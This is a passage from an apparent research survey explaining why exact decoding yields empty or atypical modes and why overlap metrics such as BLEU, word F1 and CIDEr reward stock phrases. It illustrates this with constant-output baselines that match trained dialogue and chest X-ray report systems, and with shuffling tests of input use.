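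To measure how widely the models spread their probability, Eikema and Aziz then sampled 1,000 translations of each sentence and added up the probabilities of the distinct ones. On held-out sentences, the total averaged between 16.4% and 57.8%, depending on the language pair. On separate test sets, it was 6.9% to 9.1% for English and German and below 1% for the other languages. For 37% of the held-out English sentences, all 1,000 German translations were different. No single translation, including the mode, can represent such a distribution well.

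The empty translation was rare among the samples. It appeared for 7.2% to 29.1% of the held-out sentences, depending on the language pair, and usually only once. This fits the estimate from the Chinese–English model, since an output with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has about a 10% chance of appearing in 1,000 samples. A person who read only samples might never notice the empty translation, even though exact search returns it for half of the sentences.

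A sample can match human translations in length and vocabulary and still be a poor translation. On the English–German test set, single samples averaged 20.5 on METEOR, another metric that compares words with a reference, while beam search scored 34.9. For translation into Sinhala, the two scored the same. Eikema and Aziz used samples to examine the model. To produce translations, they proposed minimum Bayes risk decoding, which returns the candidate most similar to the others rather than a random sample.

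### Why the most probable text is atypical

A biased coin shows how the most probable outcome can be unusual. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time and someone tosses it 100 times. The most probable sequence is 100 heads, with a probability of 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003. A particular sequence with 90 heads and 10 tails is 3.5 billion times less probable. But there are about 17 trillion such sequences, with a combined probability of 13%. The number of heads will be between 84 and 96 about 97% of the time.

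In information theory, typical sequences are the ones we can expect to see. Their average log-probability per toss is close to the coin's average of −0.325. The sequence of 100 heads averages −0.105 per toss, so it is too probable to be typical. Aboulalaâ uses the same coin to explain why sampling from a language model almost never yields the mode. If the most probable word at each step has a probability of 0.45, the chance of drawing it seven times in a row is about 1 in 270.

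*Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (2024) proves that texts whose probability per token is well above a language model's average make up an exponentially smaller share of all grammatical texts as length increases. Argmax decoding therefore picks its output from a very small and unrepresentative group.

Being unrepresentative is a problem if the aim is to imitate human writing, which usually contains some surprising words, but it isn't a problem for every task. Someone who has to guess each toss of the coin should say "heads" every time, even though 100 heads almost never occur. Likewise, the most probable correction of a misspelled sentence is usually the right one. Typicality explains why the mode differs from ordinary samples, but the mode can still be a good output.

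### Removing the bad modes

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, defend the search for probable outputs. They argue that even a perfectly trained model can have a bad mode if its training data contain a little noise of the wrong kind. In one of their examples, 20 good translations of a sentence are equally common, but a fraction ε of the training examples contain one of 10 bad outputs instead. Each good translation has probability (1 − ε) / 20 and each bad output has probability ε / 10, so the mode is good as long as ε is below one third. For a scientific abstract with 2¹⁰⁰ equally good versions, the limit falls to about 8 × 10⁻³⁰. If one example in a trillion is bad, the mode is bad, although a random sample will almost certainly be good.

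Müller and Sennrich's results support this argument. They replaced some training translations with copies of the source sentence. When about 10% of the examples were copies, beam search returned a copy around 50% of the time. There is only one way to copy a sentence, so a copy with probability 0.1 is the mode whenever more than nine good translations share the other 0.9 equally.

Other kinds of noise do more harm to sampling. Yoshida and colleagues imagine a collection of 100-word stories in which each word has a 10% chance of being misspelled. A perfect model of this collection would make ten spelling mistakes per story on average. The chance of sampling a story without mistakes is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. (They give it as 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which seems to be a slip.) The most probable story has no mistakes, because the correct spelling is the most probable choice for each word. Here the mode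 is highly atypical and better than almost any sample.

They tested their argument by searching for the most probable output of a fixed length. The Chinese–English model had an empty mode for 57.7% of 2,002 sentences, close to Stahlberg and Byrne's figure. The table shows the non-empty outputs this search found for one such sentence, a headline about a bombing in Thailand.

| Length in tokens | Log-probability | Most probable translation |
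|---|---|---|
| Any | −7.91 | (empty) |
| 4 | −9.22 | Four people died |
| 8 | −10.37 | In Thailand, four people died. |
| 12 | −9.60 | The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people. |

The 12-token translation is accurate and specific, but the empty output was about five times as probable. The shortest translation would fit any accident with four deaths, so a mode's length affects how generic it is as well as how complete. Yoshida and colleagues found that the longer modes were nearly always fluent and relevant, both for this model and for a version of GPT-2 they had trained on short stories. To limit computation, they searched only for outputs of up to 12 tokens.

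Fixing the length was not enough for LLaMA-7B, a decoder-only model with 7 billion parameters. Its mode was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 instructions, and many of its other modes repeated the prompt. Two versions fine-tuned to follow instructions had empty modes much less often, at 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco. This fits the argument about noise, since their fine-tuning data always contained a full response. These models still had other bad modes. For 46 instructions, Alpaca's most probable response was a placeholder meaning "no output". Empty modes were most common for open-ended requests, while most of the non-empty LLaMA modes answered factual questions that have a single answer.

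Yoshida and colleagues added a classifier to LLaMA-7B's beam search to estimate whether an unfinished output would turn out well. People preferred the resulting outputs 55% of the time and those of ordinary beam search 30.5% of the time. This is weaker evidence for their argument than the translation experiment, because they trained the classifier on the scores of a reward model, a network that predicts which responses people will like. The classifier could therefore favour good outputs in general as well as exclude the bad modes.

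Their defence of the mode also applies poorly to dialogue. A correction for length removes empty outputs but can leave stock phrases in place, as it did in Li and colleagues' film-dialogue model. Stock phrases aren't noise in the training data either, since people do say "I don't know". To exclude them, a decoder would need to detect when a reply is too generic for the message.

### Probable outputs of current models

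Beam search remains common in translation, including with large language models, according to *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026). But a larger beam can cause errors, and *Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2026) lists empty outputs, repetition and copies of the input among them, though the studies it cites for this date from 2017 to 2020.

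Recent work on general-purpose models has mostly asked whether more probable answers are more often correct. Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, tested eight decoding methods on Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and OLMo 3 models with up to 8 billion parameters, using tasks in mathematics, science, medicine, programming and following instructions. Within a set of questions, the models were often more accurate on questions where they gave their answers a higher probability. But when a model answered the same question several times, its more probable answers were on average no better, except in mathematics. Changing the decoding method or its settings to get more probable answers did not reliably improve accuracy.

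These results are evidence against the assumption that a better search for probable text will give better text, but they don't show what the modes of current models look like. Zenn and Geiping used beams of at most 3 and corrected for length, and their beam-search outputs were usually less probable than low-temperature samples. They also measured correctness, which doesn't show whether an answer is generic, since a generic answer can be correct.

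*Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) recommends using probability only to discard poor answers. It tested a log-probability cut-off for separating right answers from wrong ones. Performance improved as the cut-off rose from a very low value, but dropped once it passed −1.0. The drop is weak evidence against highly probable answers, because a cut-off that is too strict also rejects many correct but less probable answers.

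Post-training may have made the choice of decoding rule less important. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) compares Llama 2 and Llama 3 models before and after post-training using the branching factor, the exponential of the model's average entropy per token, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. Over ten tokens, a branching factor of 5 gives almost 10 million plausible texts, while a factor of 1.2 gives about six. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), a thesis that includes this work, reports that post-training sharply concentrates the probability early in the output and makes the results more stable. When a model writes out its reasoning first, the concentration extends to later parts of the text and the output becomes less sensitive to the decoding rule. Sampling from such a model can therefore produce much the same text repeatedly, even without searching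 for the mode.

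## Why overlap metrics score stock phrases well

An overlap metric compares an output with one or a few of the many texts that people could have written. The output with the best expected score is the one closest on average to all of those texts, even if nobody would have written it. The metric therefore favours wording that many of the texts share, which is usually less informative than the wording that differs between them.

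To make this exact, take a single input. Let r be a reply drawn at random from those people would write, and let s(c, r) be the metric's score for a candidate c when r is the reference. The best candidate is

c* = argmax over c of E[s(c, r)]

where E is the average over r. Now suppose a system draws each reply with exactly the probability that people would write it. Its expected score is the average of E[s(c, r)] over those replies. An average cannot be higher than the maximum, so the system cannot beat c*. It can only tie, and only if every reply that people write scores as well as c*. The same limit applies to a person who answers the message, because that answer is also a single draw from what people write.

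The argument holds for any s, so it applies to any metric that averages the scores of individual outputs, such as word F1, ROUGE-L and CIDEr. It holds only approximately for BLEU, because BLEU pools its counts over a whole test set.

### Four replies to one question

Suppose someone asks "What did you do on Saturday?" and people give four replies equally often: "i went to the beach", "i went to a concert", "i stayed home and read" and "i went hiking". The table shows the word F1 of several candidates against each reply.

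| Candidate | beach | concert | stayed home | hiking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| i went to | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.604 |
| i went to the | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.587 |
| i went to the beach | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.575 |
| i went to a concert | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.575 |
| i went hiking | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.563 |
| i stayed home and read | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.413 |
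| i don't know | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.271 |

A system that copied people perfectly would give each real reply a quarter of the time and average 0.531. The best real reply averages 0.575. The fragment "i went to the" averages 0.587, even though it doesn't say where the person went. Dropping "the" raises the average to 0.604, the highest any string reaches, so "i went to" is c*.

Even 0.531 overstates how well the real replies score, because there are only four of them, so a sampled reply matches the reference exactly a quarter of the time. Such matches are rare in real conversation. If we count only the cases where the sampled reply and the reference differ, the average falls to 0.375.

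The best candidate stops after "to" because adding any other word would lower its expected F1. A candidate of n words that shares o words with a reference of m words has an F1 of 2o / (n + m). Adding a word that the reference contains with probability p changes the expected score to 2(o + p) / (n + m + 1), which is higher only if p is greater than o / (n + m), or half the current F1. At a score of 0.604, a new word therefore has to occur in more than about 30% of the replies. "To" occurs in half of them, but each remaining word occurs in only one of the four. (The rule is approximate here because the replies differ in length.) Precision alone rises only if p is greater than o / n, which is a stricter condition.

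A correct detail can lower a caption's score. *Generating Diverse and Meaningful Captions* (Lindh, Ross and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a caption that mentions a purple flower when the reference leaves out the colour. If half of all people write "a flower in a vase" and half write "a purple flower in a vase", including the colour makes no difference to the expected F1. If fewer than half mention the colour, leaving it out gives a higher expected F1, even though the flower is purple.

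People mention some kinds of detail much more often than others. *Microsoft COCO Captions* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2015) compared the captions that different people wrote for the same photograph. Someone who sees an elephant will probably mention it, but people use adjectives such as "bright" inconsistently. A caption would therefore usually score lower without "elephant" but higher without "bright".

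### The best-scoring output and the mode

If a metric gives 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else, an output's expected score is the probability that someone writes it, so the output with the highest expected score, c*, is the mode. With partial credit, replies that resemble an output can also add to its expected score, so c* can differ from the mode.

The most probable reply can be very different from the reply with the highest expected score. In the earlier example about "What did you do today?", the mode was "Not much", with a probability of 0.05, and the 200 specific replies combined "I" with one of ten verbs and one of twenty endings. If each ending is one word and we ignore the other 15% of replies, "Not much" has an expected word F1 of 0.05, because it shares no words with the specific replies. A specific reply averages about 0.31 and the single word "I" averages 0.40, so a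 decoder that returned the mode would score poorly. "I don't know" does badly in the table above for the same reason.

A captioning model provides a real example. Borgeaud and Emerson (2019), in *Leveraging Sentence Similarity in Natural Language Generation*, show ten captions that beam search found for one photograph. The most probable was "a couple of people that are sitting on a bench", with a probability of 0.0023. Borgeaud and Emerson instead had the captions vote for each other. Each caption's vote counted in proportion to its probability and to the share of its word pairs that the other caption contained. The winner was "a black and white photo of a man sitting on a bench", which had about a third of the probability but shared many word pairs with the rest. It is also the more detailed of the two, so the most representative output is not always blander than the mode. (With BLEU as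 the measure of similarity, this procedure becomes minimum Bayes risk decoding.)

Stock wording can be both the mode and the best-scoring output if many people use it and the other replies have little wording in common, so that no alternative gets much partial credit. The second condition is easier to meet when the metric uses long n-grams. Suppose 5% of people reply "I don't know what you mean". This sentence then has an expected four-word precision of at least 0.05. A specific reply that 0.4% of people write scores 0.004, plus credit for the rare four-word runs it shares with other replies. A metric that depends on long matches therefore comes closer to rewarding only exact matches, and the best-scoring output, c*, moves towards the mode.

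This fits the official scores from a 2019 dialogue contest, reprinted in *Promoting Diversity for End-to-End Conversation Response Generation* (Ruan, Ling and colleagues, 2019). A fake system that always gave this reply scored below the best entry when BLEU counted only single words or sequences of up to two words, but above it when BLEU counted sequences of up to three or four words.

Dialogue researchers have used the expected-score argument to explain why a model can outscore people. In *DIALOGPT*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained a decoder-only model with 345 million parameters on Reddit conversations. They tested it on messages with six human replies each, using five as references and scoring the sixth in the same way as the model's reply. The model's beam-search replies had a BLEU score of 6.05%, almost twice the 3.13% of the human replies. They wrote that the higher score probably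 did not mean the model's replies were more realistic than human ones. A well-trained model tends to produce a reply near the centre of all possible replies, which can be closer to the five references than a sixth person's reply is.

This explains the human score well, but Zhang and colleagues also say that a model lands near the centre because training makes it generate the most likely response. That doesn't follow, because the most likely response can be far from the centre, as "Not much" was. The winning replies also weren't all stock phrases. Their distinct-2 was 51%, compared with 67% for the human replies and 40% for the same model without beam search.

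### What sampling costs

Random sampling reproduces a model's distribution, so by this argument it should score lower than decoding rules that aim for a single central output. Borgeaud and Emerson measured the difference on image captioning and English–German translation. For captioning, they used a recurrent encoder-decoder and photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with five human captions each. For translation, they trained a large transformer. The table gives BLEU scores on a scale of 0 to 100.

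| Decoding rule | Captions | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 25.39 | 24.04 |
| Beam search, width 10 | 27.16 | 24.91 |
| Top-k sampling, k = 4 | 17.15 | 17.39 |
| Top-k sampling, k = 10 | 13.79 | 15.21 |
| Top-p sampling, p = 0.9 | 13.62 | 10.10 |

Sampling from only the four most probable words at each step lowered caption scores by ten points, and the other two settings lowered them by more than 13. Translation scores fell by nearly as much, although a translation model has far less freedom in what it can output.

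Some of the drop in BLEU from beam search to top-p sampling comes from bad samples, not from the metric's bias toward central outputs. Chen and colleagues collected one extra human caption for every COCO test photograph and scored it against the five existing ones. These captions got a BLEU score of 21.7, which is about what a perfect imitation of human captioning would get from random sampling. Of the 13 or so points lost, five or six would then come from varying as much as people do, and the other eight from errors that a better model would not make. This split is only approximate because the two studies used different photographs and software.

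Sampling also lowers BLEU when the outputs are very specific. In *Conversational Question Reformulation via Sequence-to-Sequence Architectures and Pretrained Language Models*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2020) trained T5, an encoder-decoder with 220 million parameters, to rewrite questions so that they make sense outside a conversation, such as by replacing "he" with a name. The people who wrote the references had to change as little as possible, so there is usually one obvious answer. On a set of 479 questions, greedy search scored 75.07 BLEU and a beam of 10 scored 76.22. Top-k sampling scored worse as k grew. No stock phrase could do well here, because every question needs its own rewrite. A lower BLEU score under sampling is therefore not evidence that the better-scoring outputs were generic, since they may only have been closer to the reference.

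These differences still affect which outputs appear in research papers. A team that picks its decoding rule by BLEU will normally end up with beam search, regardless of which outputs people would have preferred. The survey by Schmidtová and colleagues suggests that few teams think much about which metric to use, since 77% of the metric uses it recorded had no stated reason.

### Human captions on the COCO leaderboard

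If a human caption is one random draw, it should score lower than a system caption close to c*. The 2015 COCO captioning challenge tested this with 15 systems and a set of human captions. *Show and Tell* (2016) describes Google's entry, which tied for first place. The table compares that entry's scores with those of the human captions, using five references. The last column gives the human captions' rank among the 16 entries, which the organisers calculated using 40 references.

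| Measure | Google's system | Human captions | Human rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.309 | 0.217 | 13th |
| ROUGE-L | 0.530 | 0.484 | 11th |
| CIDEr | 0.943 | 0.854 | 6th |
| METEOR | 0.254 | 0.252 | 3rd |
| Judged at least as good as a human caption | 27.3% | 63.8% | 1st |

Human judges preferred the human captions by a wide margin and rated them more correct and more detailed, but the captions ranked fourth from last by BLEU. They ranked higher under METEOR than under the other metrics, perhaps because METEOR also gives credit for synonyms and words with the same stem, so an unusual word choice lowers the score less.

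The ranking is good evidence that the metrics undervalue human captions, but weaker evidence about which metric is best overall. *CLIPScore* (2021) warns that, with so few systems in the comparison, even random scores can seem to agree with the human judges if someone generates them enough times.

The instructions given to the reference writers probably strengthened the effect. Chen and colleagues report that the writers had to describe the important parts of the scene, leave out unimportant details and give nobody a proper name. A system that named the people in a photograph or picked out an odd detail would have had little chance of matching a reference.

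High-scoring captions could be central but still specific, so to find out whether the metrics reward generic captions, we need to know how often a model gives different photographs the same caption. Borgeaud and Emerson counted this for 40,504 COCO photographs. With a beam of 2, their model produced 9,208 different captions and scored 26.83 BLEU. With a beam of 10, it produced 5,488, an average of more than seven photographs per caption, and BLEU rose slightly to 27.16. With a beam of 100, it produced only 4,150, and BLEU fell to 26.31.

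BLEU scores can therefore stay high when captions repeat across many photographs, but more repetition does not always raise them. *Show and Tell* found a stronger effect in the same direction. When the beam was reduced from 20 to 3, the share of captions copied word for word from the training data fell from 80% to 60%, and BLEU rose by more than two points.

Lindh and colleagues trained a captioning model to be more specific by adding a second network to a standard encoder-decoder. The second network tries to find a photograph from its caption. During further training, the captioning model scored higher when its caption fitted the right photograph better than a similar one. The table compares the original model with one version of the retrained model.

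| Measure | Original | Trained for specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Different captions, % of all captions | 76.3 | 84.5 |
| Different words used | 812 | 1,064 |
| Right photograph among the top ten, % | 43.3 | 49.7 |
| BLEU | 0.320 | 0.306 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.545 | 0.533 |
| CIDEr | 1.036 | 0.977 |

The retrained model used a wider range of words, repeated itself less and wrote captions that made the photographs easier to find, yet it scored lower on every overlap metric. Its captions were about as long as before, so length does not explain the lower scores. The metrics may have been right in some cases. For one photograph, the retrained model described a wooden structure but left out the skateboard, which was less unusual but more relevant. Some of the improvement in finding photographs is also to be expected, because the network used to measure it had guided the training.

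Waheed and An (2025), in *Image Embedding Sampling Method for Diverse Captioning*, report that small captioning models such as BLIP, which has 446 million parameters, still tend towards general descriptions. They compared several captions for each photograph and found that only 39% of the word pairs in BLIP's captions were distinct, even with top-p sampling, compared with 75% in captions written by people. This measures variety among captions for one photograph, so it does not directly show that BLIP gives different photographs the same caption.

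### When the metrics penalise stock phrases

A stock phrase's expected score depends on how often its words occur in the references, so the choice of references can remove the reward. Li and colleagues' Twitter test set had interesting references, which put dull outputs at a disadvantage. Their other test set came from film scripts and contained only replies of 6 to 18 words, so a bare "I don't know" could never be a reference. On both sets, methods that penalise generic replies increased BLEU, from 4.31 to as much as 5.22 on Twitter and from 1.28 to as much as 1.74 on the film scripts. The gains might have been smaller if the references had reflected how often people really say "I don't know".

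Using several references can help or hurt, depending on how the metric combines them. CIDEr averages over the references, so adding more makes the score more reliable but doesn't change which candidate has the best expected score. BLEU counts an n-gram as a match if it occurs in any reference, which is closer to taking the best match. In the example with four replies, suppose we score each candidate by its best F1 against several randomly drawn references. With two references, "i went to" averages 0.70 and a random real reply averages 0.68. With three, the random reply scores higher, 0.77 to 0.73, because it now has a good chance of matching a reference exactly.

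A few references are likely to include a given specific reply when only four replies are possible, but they cover very little when there are hundreds. A specific reply with a probability of 0.004 has a 2% chance of appearing among five references, while a stock reply with a probability of 0.05 has a 23% chance. With five references, stock replies can therefore match often, while most specific replies still match nothing.

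Yoshino, Hori and colleagues (2019) report in *Dialog System Technology Challenge 7* that the constant reply beat every submitted system when BLEU was computed with five references, but lost to almost all of them when it was computed with one. They suspect that at least one of the five references was often evasive, which gave the constant reply a high score even if the other four were about something else. On COCO, the human captions ranked 13th by BLEU despite 40 references, so a large number of references doesn't guarantee a fair comparison.

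A metric can also give common words less weight. CIDEr does this for captions, and NIST, a variant of BLEU, weights each n-gram by how much information it carries. In the dialogue contest, NIST scored the constant reply far below even randomly chosen ones. However, it did not always score human replies highest. Zhang and colleagues' model scored higher than the human replies on the contest data (2.97 to 2.65), but lower on a second set of Reddit messages (3.50 to 4.25).

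*Describing like Humans* (Wang and Chan, 2019) gives an example of the weighting's effect. The reference caption is "a group of people are playing football on a grass covered field". Under ROUGE-L, "a group of people are watching TV" scores 0.553, while "some guys are playing football on a grassy ground" scores only 0.489. The wrong caption scores higher because it shares the reference's opening words, which would suit thousands of photographs. Under CIDEr, rescaled so that a perfect match scores 1, the wrong caption scores 0.072 and the right one 0.441.

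Even with this weighting, systems have an incentive to choose common words. A rare word earns points only if the reference contains it. Otherwise, its high weight makes the candidate's vector longer without adding to the overlap, which lowers the cosine similarity. A system trained to increase CIDEr should therefore avoid rare words unless it is fairly sure that people would use them. Wang and Chan found that fine-tuning a model with CIDEr as the reward drastically reduced its vocabulary, and that repeated samples for one photograph were almost always the same. Lindh and colleagues' more specific captions also lowered the CIDEr score by about 6%, compared with about 4% for BLEU. Vedantam and colleagues designed CIDEr to measure agreement with what most people write, which by definition excludes unusual details.

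Length penalties discourage stock phrases only if the phrases are short. BLEU's brevity penalty multiplies the score of "I love you" by exp(1 − 10/3), or about 0.10, when the reference has ten words. The version of CIDEr on the COCO server reduces the score of any caption whose length differs from the reference's. A difference of six words reduces the score by 39%.

Using several references can also weaken the brevity penalty. The COCO server compares each caption's length with that of the reference closest in length, so a short output escapes the penalty if one of the references is also short. This may have helped the constant reply in the dialogue contest, which counted as eight tokens, while human replies averaged almost 19. Against a single reference of average length, the penalty would have cut its score by about three quarters. Even with a single reference, "I don't know what you are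 talking about" incurs no brevity penalty if that reference has eight words or fewer.

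## Outputs that ignore the input and still score well

A constant-output baseline tests a metric by scoring a system that gives the same output for every input. If this system scores as well as a trained one, the trained system's score is no evidence that it used its input. The trained system may still have used its input, because two very different sets of outputs can get the same score.

Shuffling tests whether a system uses its input. Researchers randomly reassign the system's test-set outputs among the inputs and score them again. This preserves the length, vocabulary and style of the outputs and breaks only their link with the inputs, so a large drop in score means that the system used its input in a way the metric can detect. Let s(cᵢ, rⱼ) be the metric's score when the output for input i is compared with the reference for input j. The original score is the average of s(cᵢ, rᵢ) over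 all inputs, and the shuffled score is typically close to the average of s(cᵢ, rⱼ) over all pairs of i and j.

The two tests are related. If a system always gave the output c₁, it would score the average of s(c₁, rⱼ) over all j, and the same goes for c₂, c₃ and the rest. The shuffled score is roughly the average of these constant-output scores, so at least one of the system's own outputs would score about that well if the system gave it every time. A system that loses nothing from shuffling could therefore return one fixed output without lowering its score. (For BLEU, this holds only approximately.)

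### Frequent words in a dialogue contest

Twenty-three teams entered the 2018 ConvAI2 contest with systems for small talk between strangers. The training data came from crowdworkers who chatted in pairs, each playing an invented person with traits such as "I have four children". One of the three automatic metrics was word F1 against the human-written reply.

The organisers of the ConvAI2 contest found that a system could beat every entry on F1 by always replying "i am you to do and your is like", a string they made by picking several frequent words from the training set (Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues, 2019, *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)*). On the hidden test set, this reply scored 19.6 out of 100, compared with 19.5 for the best entry, from a team at Hugging Face, and 16.2 for the contest's own encoder-decoder baseline with attention. On the validation set,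 the reply scored 20.5 and the Hugging Face entry scored 19.1.

All of these scores are low, so they are easy to match. If the reference has ten words, the nine-word string gets an F1 of 2 × 2 / (9 + 10) = 0.21 by sharing only two of them, and many first-person messages contain "i" and "to". F1 ignores word order, so the string can get this score even though it makes no sense.

Hugging Face's system did use the conversation. In another of the contest's tests, systems had to pick the real next message from 20 candidates, 19 of them random. Hugging Face's system was right 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. The near-tie on F1 is therefore evidence against the metric rather than the system.

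A grammatical stock phrase can also score well. In the 2019 dialogue contest, the constant reply "I don't know what you mean" scored 2.87% on BLEU, while Yoshino and colleagues report 1.83% for the best submitted system. In the official results that Ruan and colleagues reprint, the stock reply also beat the human replies, 6.06% to 5.72%, when BLEU counted sequences of up to three words.

### A normal report for every chest X-ray

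A constant output fits radiology reports even better than it fits small talk. Much of the findings section of a chest X-ray report, which covers the heart, lungs and bones, rules out problems with phrases such as "no pleural effusion" (no fluid around the lungs). Pino, Parra and colleagues (2020), in *Inspecting state of the art performance and NLP metrics*, found that about 76% of the sentences in the IU X-ray dataset describe no abnormality. The dataset, also called Open-I, is a public collection of almost 4,000 reports from Indiana University.

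Pino and colleagues built a constant report from some of the most common normal sentences. They compared it with four published systems, including one from *Clinically Accurate Chest X-Ray Report Generation* (Liu, Hsu and colleagues, 2019), and with an encoder-decoder they trained themselves. To measure accuracy, they used a program to label reports for 14 conditions, then checked how often the labels for the generated report matched those for the radiologist's.

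| Reports | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | CIDEr-D | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four published systems | 0.081–0.189 | 0.311–0.380 | 0.280–1.490 | 0.902–0.916 | – |
| Pino and colleagues' encoder-decoder | 0.117 | 0.338 | 0.284 | 0.912 | 0.505 |
| Constant normal report | 0.165 | 0.357 | 0.293 | 0.915 | 0.500 |
| Random report from the training set | 0.075 | 0.264 | 0.112 | 0.894 | 0.508 |

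The constant report scored higher on BLEU-4 than three of the four published systems, and more than twice as high as real reports drawn at random. This fits the expected-score argument, since a random report contains details that rarely match another patient's.

The last column gives the AUC (area under the ROC curve), which for yes-or-no answers is the average of the share of patients with a disease that the system detects and the share of patients without it that the system clears. A constant report that never mentions a disease detects 0% and clears 100%, so its AUC is 0.5. The encoder-decoder that Pino and colleagues trained had an accuracy of 0.912 but an AUC of only 0.505, so it detected almost nothing. They had no AUC values for the published systems, some of which may have been better at detection than their accuracy suggests.

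In one of Pino and colleagues' examples, the patient has an enlarged heart and overexpanded lungs. A constant report describing a normal heart and clear lungs gets two of its three sentences wrong but still scores 0.56 on BLEU and 0.676 on ROUGE-L.

Accuracy is misleading here because most patients have few of the conditions or none. Liu and colleagues found that only 5.4% of the disease labels in Open-I were positive, compared with 16.7% in MIMIC-CXR, a much larger collection from a Boston hospital. They tested a baseline that marks every condition as absent. Its accuracy on Open-I was 0.911, in the middle of the range for trained systems (0.902 to 0.918). On MIMIC-CXR it scored 0.828, below all the trained systems (0.834 to 0.868). A dataset with more positive labels makes it easier to see whether a system uses the image, although even on MIMIC-CXR the best system beat the baseline by only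 four percentage points.

Liu and colleagues also trained a language model to produce report-style text without X-ray input. On Open-I, it had a ROUGE score of 0.291, close to the 0.306 and 0.313 of two captioning systems that used the image. One version of Liu and colleagues' own system, trained further with a reward only for correct disease labels, scored 0.244.

### Fixed reports and shuffled reports

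Pino and colleagues wrote their fixed report by hand, but a fixed report can score higher if researchers fit it to the metric. Babar, van Laarhoven and Marchiori (2021) did this in two ways in *Encoder-decoder models for chest X-ray report generation*. First, they scored every report in the training set against all the others and kept the one with the best result. They did this separately for BLEU-4, CIDEr-D and label accuracy, which gave three different fixed reports.

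The second way was to build a new report from frequent words. Babar and colleagues chose the most frequent words, repeating the very common ones, to match the length of an average report. They then joined the words into progressively longer fragments, following the most common word pairs in the training data. The result was ungrammatical and made no medical sense, but it had the highest BLEU scores of all for single words (0.508, against 0.364 for the best system they trained) and for word pairs.

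For comparison, the researchers trained three systems on Open-I. SA&T (Show, Attend and Tell) adds attention to the Show and Tell captioning design, MRA writes the report one sentence at a time, and CDGPT2 generates the text with the language model GPT-2. The researchers also shuffled each system's reports among the patients. The table gives averages over five test sets of 250 patients each.

| Reports | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | CIDEr-D | Accuracy |
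|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA&T | 0.105 | 0.298 | 0.330 | 0.870 |
| SA&T, shuffled | 0.088 | 0.285 | 0.290 | 0.862 |
| MRA | 0.094 | 0.280 | 0.080 | 0.874 |
| MRA, shuffled | 0.092 | 0.269 | 0.067 | 0.875 |
| CDGPT2 | 0.107 | 0.311 | 0.324 | 0.863 |
| CDGPT2, shuffled | 0.092 | 0.288 | 0.221 | 0.854 |
| Fixed, chosen for BLEU-4 | 0.130 | 0.277 | 0.267 | 0.910 |
| Fixed, chosen for CIDEr-D | 0.116 | 0.273 | 0.321 | 0.868 |
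| Fixed, built from frequent words | 0.115 | 0.276 | 0.260 | 0.743 |

These figures are for reports with both sections. When Babar and colleagues used only the findings section, the fixed report they had chosen for accuracy scored 0.91, and SA&T scored 0.877.

About 70% of the patients had normal reports, which explains much of the fixed reports' success. But the fixed report chosen for BLEU-4 was also more accurate than SA&T on the abnormal cases, by 0.905 to 0.855. A patient with an abnormality usually has only one or two of the 14 conditions. If the patient has one, a report that lists all 14 as absent is still right about 13 of them, or 93%. SA&T presumably lost points by naming conditions that the patient didn't have.

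Shuffling lowered the scores only slightly, and only one drop, in CDGPT2's ROUGE score, was statistically significant. Babar and colleagues concluded that the systems did not make effective use of the image. That conclusion is fair, but the image may still have had some effect. Every score in the table fell for SA&T and CDGPT2, and CDGPT2's CIDEr-D score fell by about a third. With test sets of 250 patients, a small real effect can easily fail to reach significance.

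The share of normal patients also limits what shuffling can reveal. If a system gave every normal patient a normal report, 70% of these reports would still go to normal patients after shuffling. About half of all patients (0.7 × 0.7 = 49%) would still have a correct normal report, so even a system with perfect diagnoses might lose less of its score than one would expect.

### Why CIDEr and ROUGE behaved differently

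The fixed reports did worst on CIDEr-D and ROUGE. CIDEr gives little weight to phrases that most references share, and a fixed normal report consists mostly of such phrases. The report chosen for BLEU-4 scored 0.267 on CIDEr-D, below SA&T's 0.330.

But this protection is weak. When Babar and colleagues chose the fixed report by its CIDEr-D score, it scored 0.321, almost the same as SA&T and CDGPT2. Every fixed report shares phrases with some patients' reports, and the search found one whose less common phrases matched often enough to reach that score.

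Pino and colleagues' comparison seems to show a much larger gap, with 0.293 for the constant report and 1.490 for Liu and colleagues' system. Part of this gap probably comes from differences in how the scores were calculated. Babar and colleagues' version of SA&T scored 0.396 on the findings section, while Liu and colleagues had reported 1.276 for the same design on the same dataset. The other metrics roughly agreed, and Babar and colleagues could not explain the difference. Liu and colleagues' language model without images scored 0.747, well above Pino and colleagues' constant report, so the two sets of scores are hardly comparable. Liu and colleagues' best system scored about twice as high as their model without images, a much smaller gap than the fivefold one in Pino and colleagues' comparison.

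Babar and colleagues attributed the lower ROUGE scores to recall, since a single report can cover only a small part of what radiologists write about different patients. The version of ROUGE-L they used does weight recall slightly more than precision. But they didn't select a fixed report to score well on ROUGE, because the search would have taken too long, so their fixed reports were at a disadvantage on this metric. Pino and colleagues' constant report had a higher ROUGE-L score than two of the four published systems, which suggests that ROUGE also does little to penalize generic reports.

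### Giving the model another patient's image

Shuffling detects dependence on the image only if that dependence affects the score. A more direct test is to change the image and check whether the output changes. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* with eight systems that answer yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. They kept the question the same but replaced the X-ray with one from another patient, who either matched the first patient on the relevant finding or did not.

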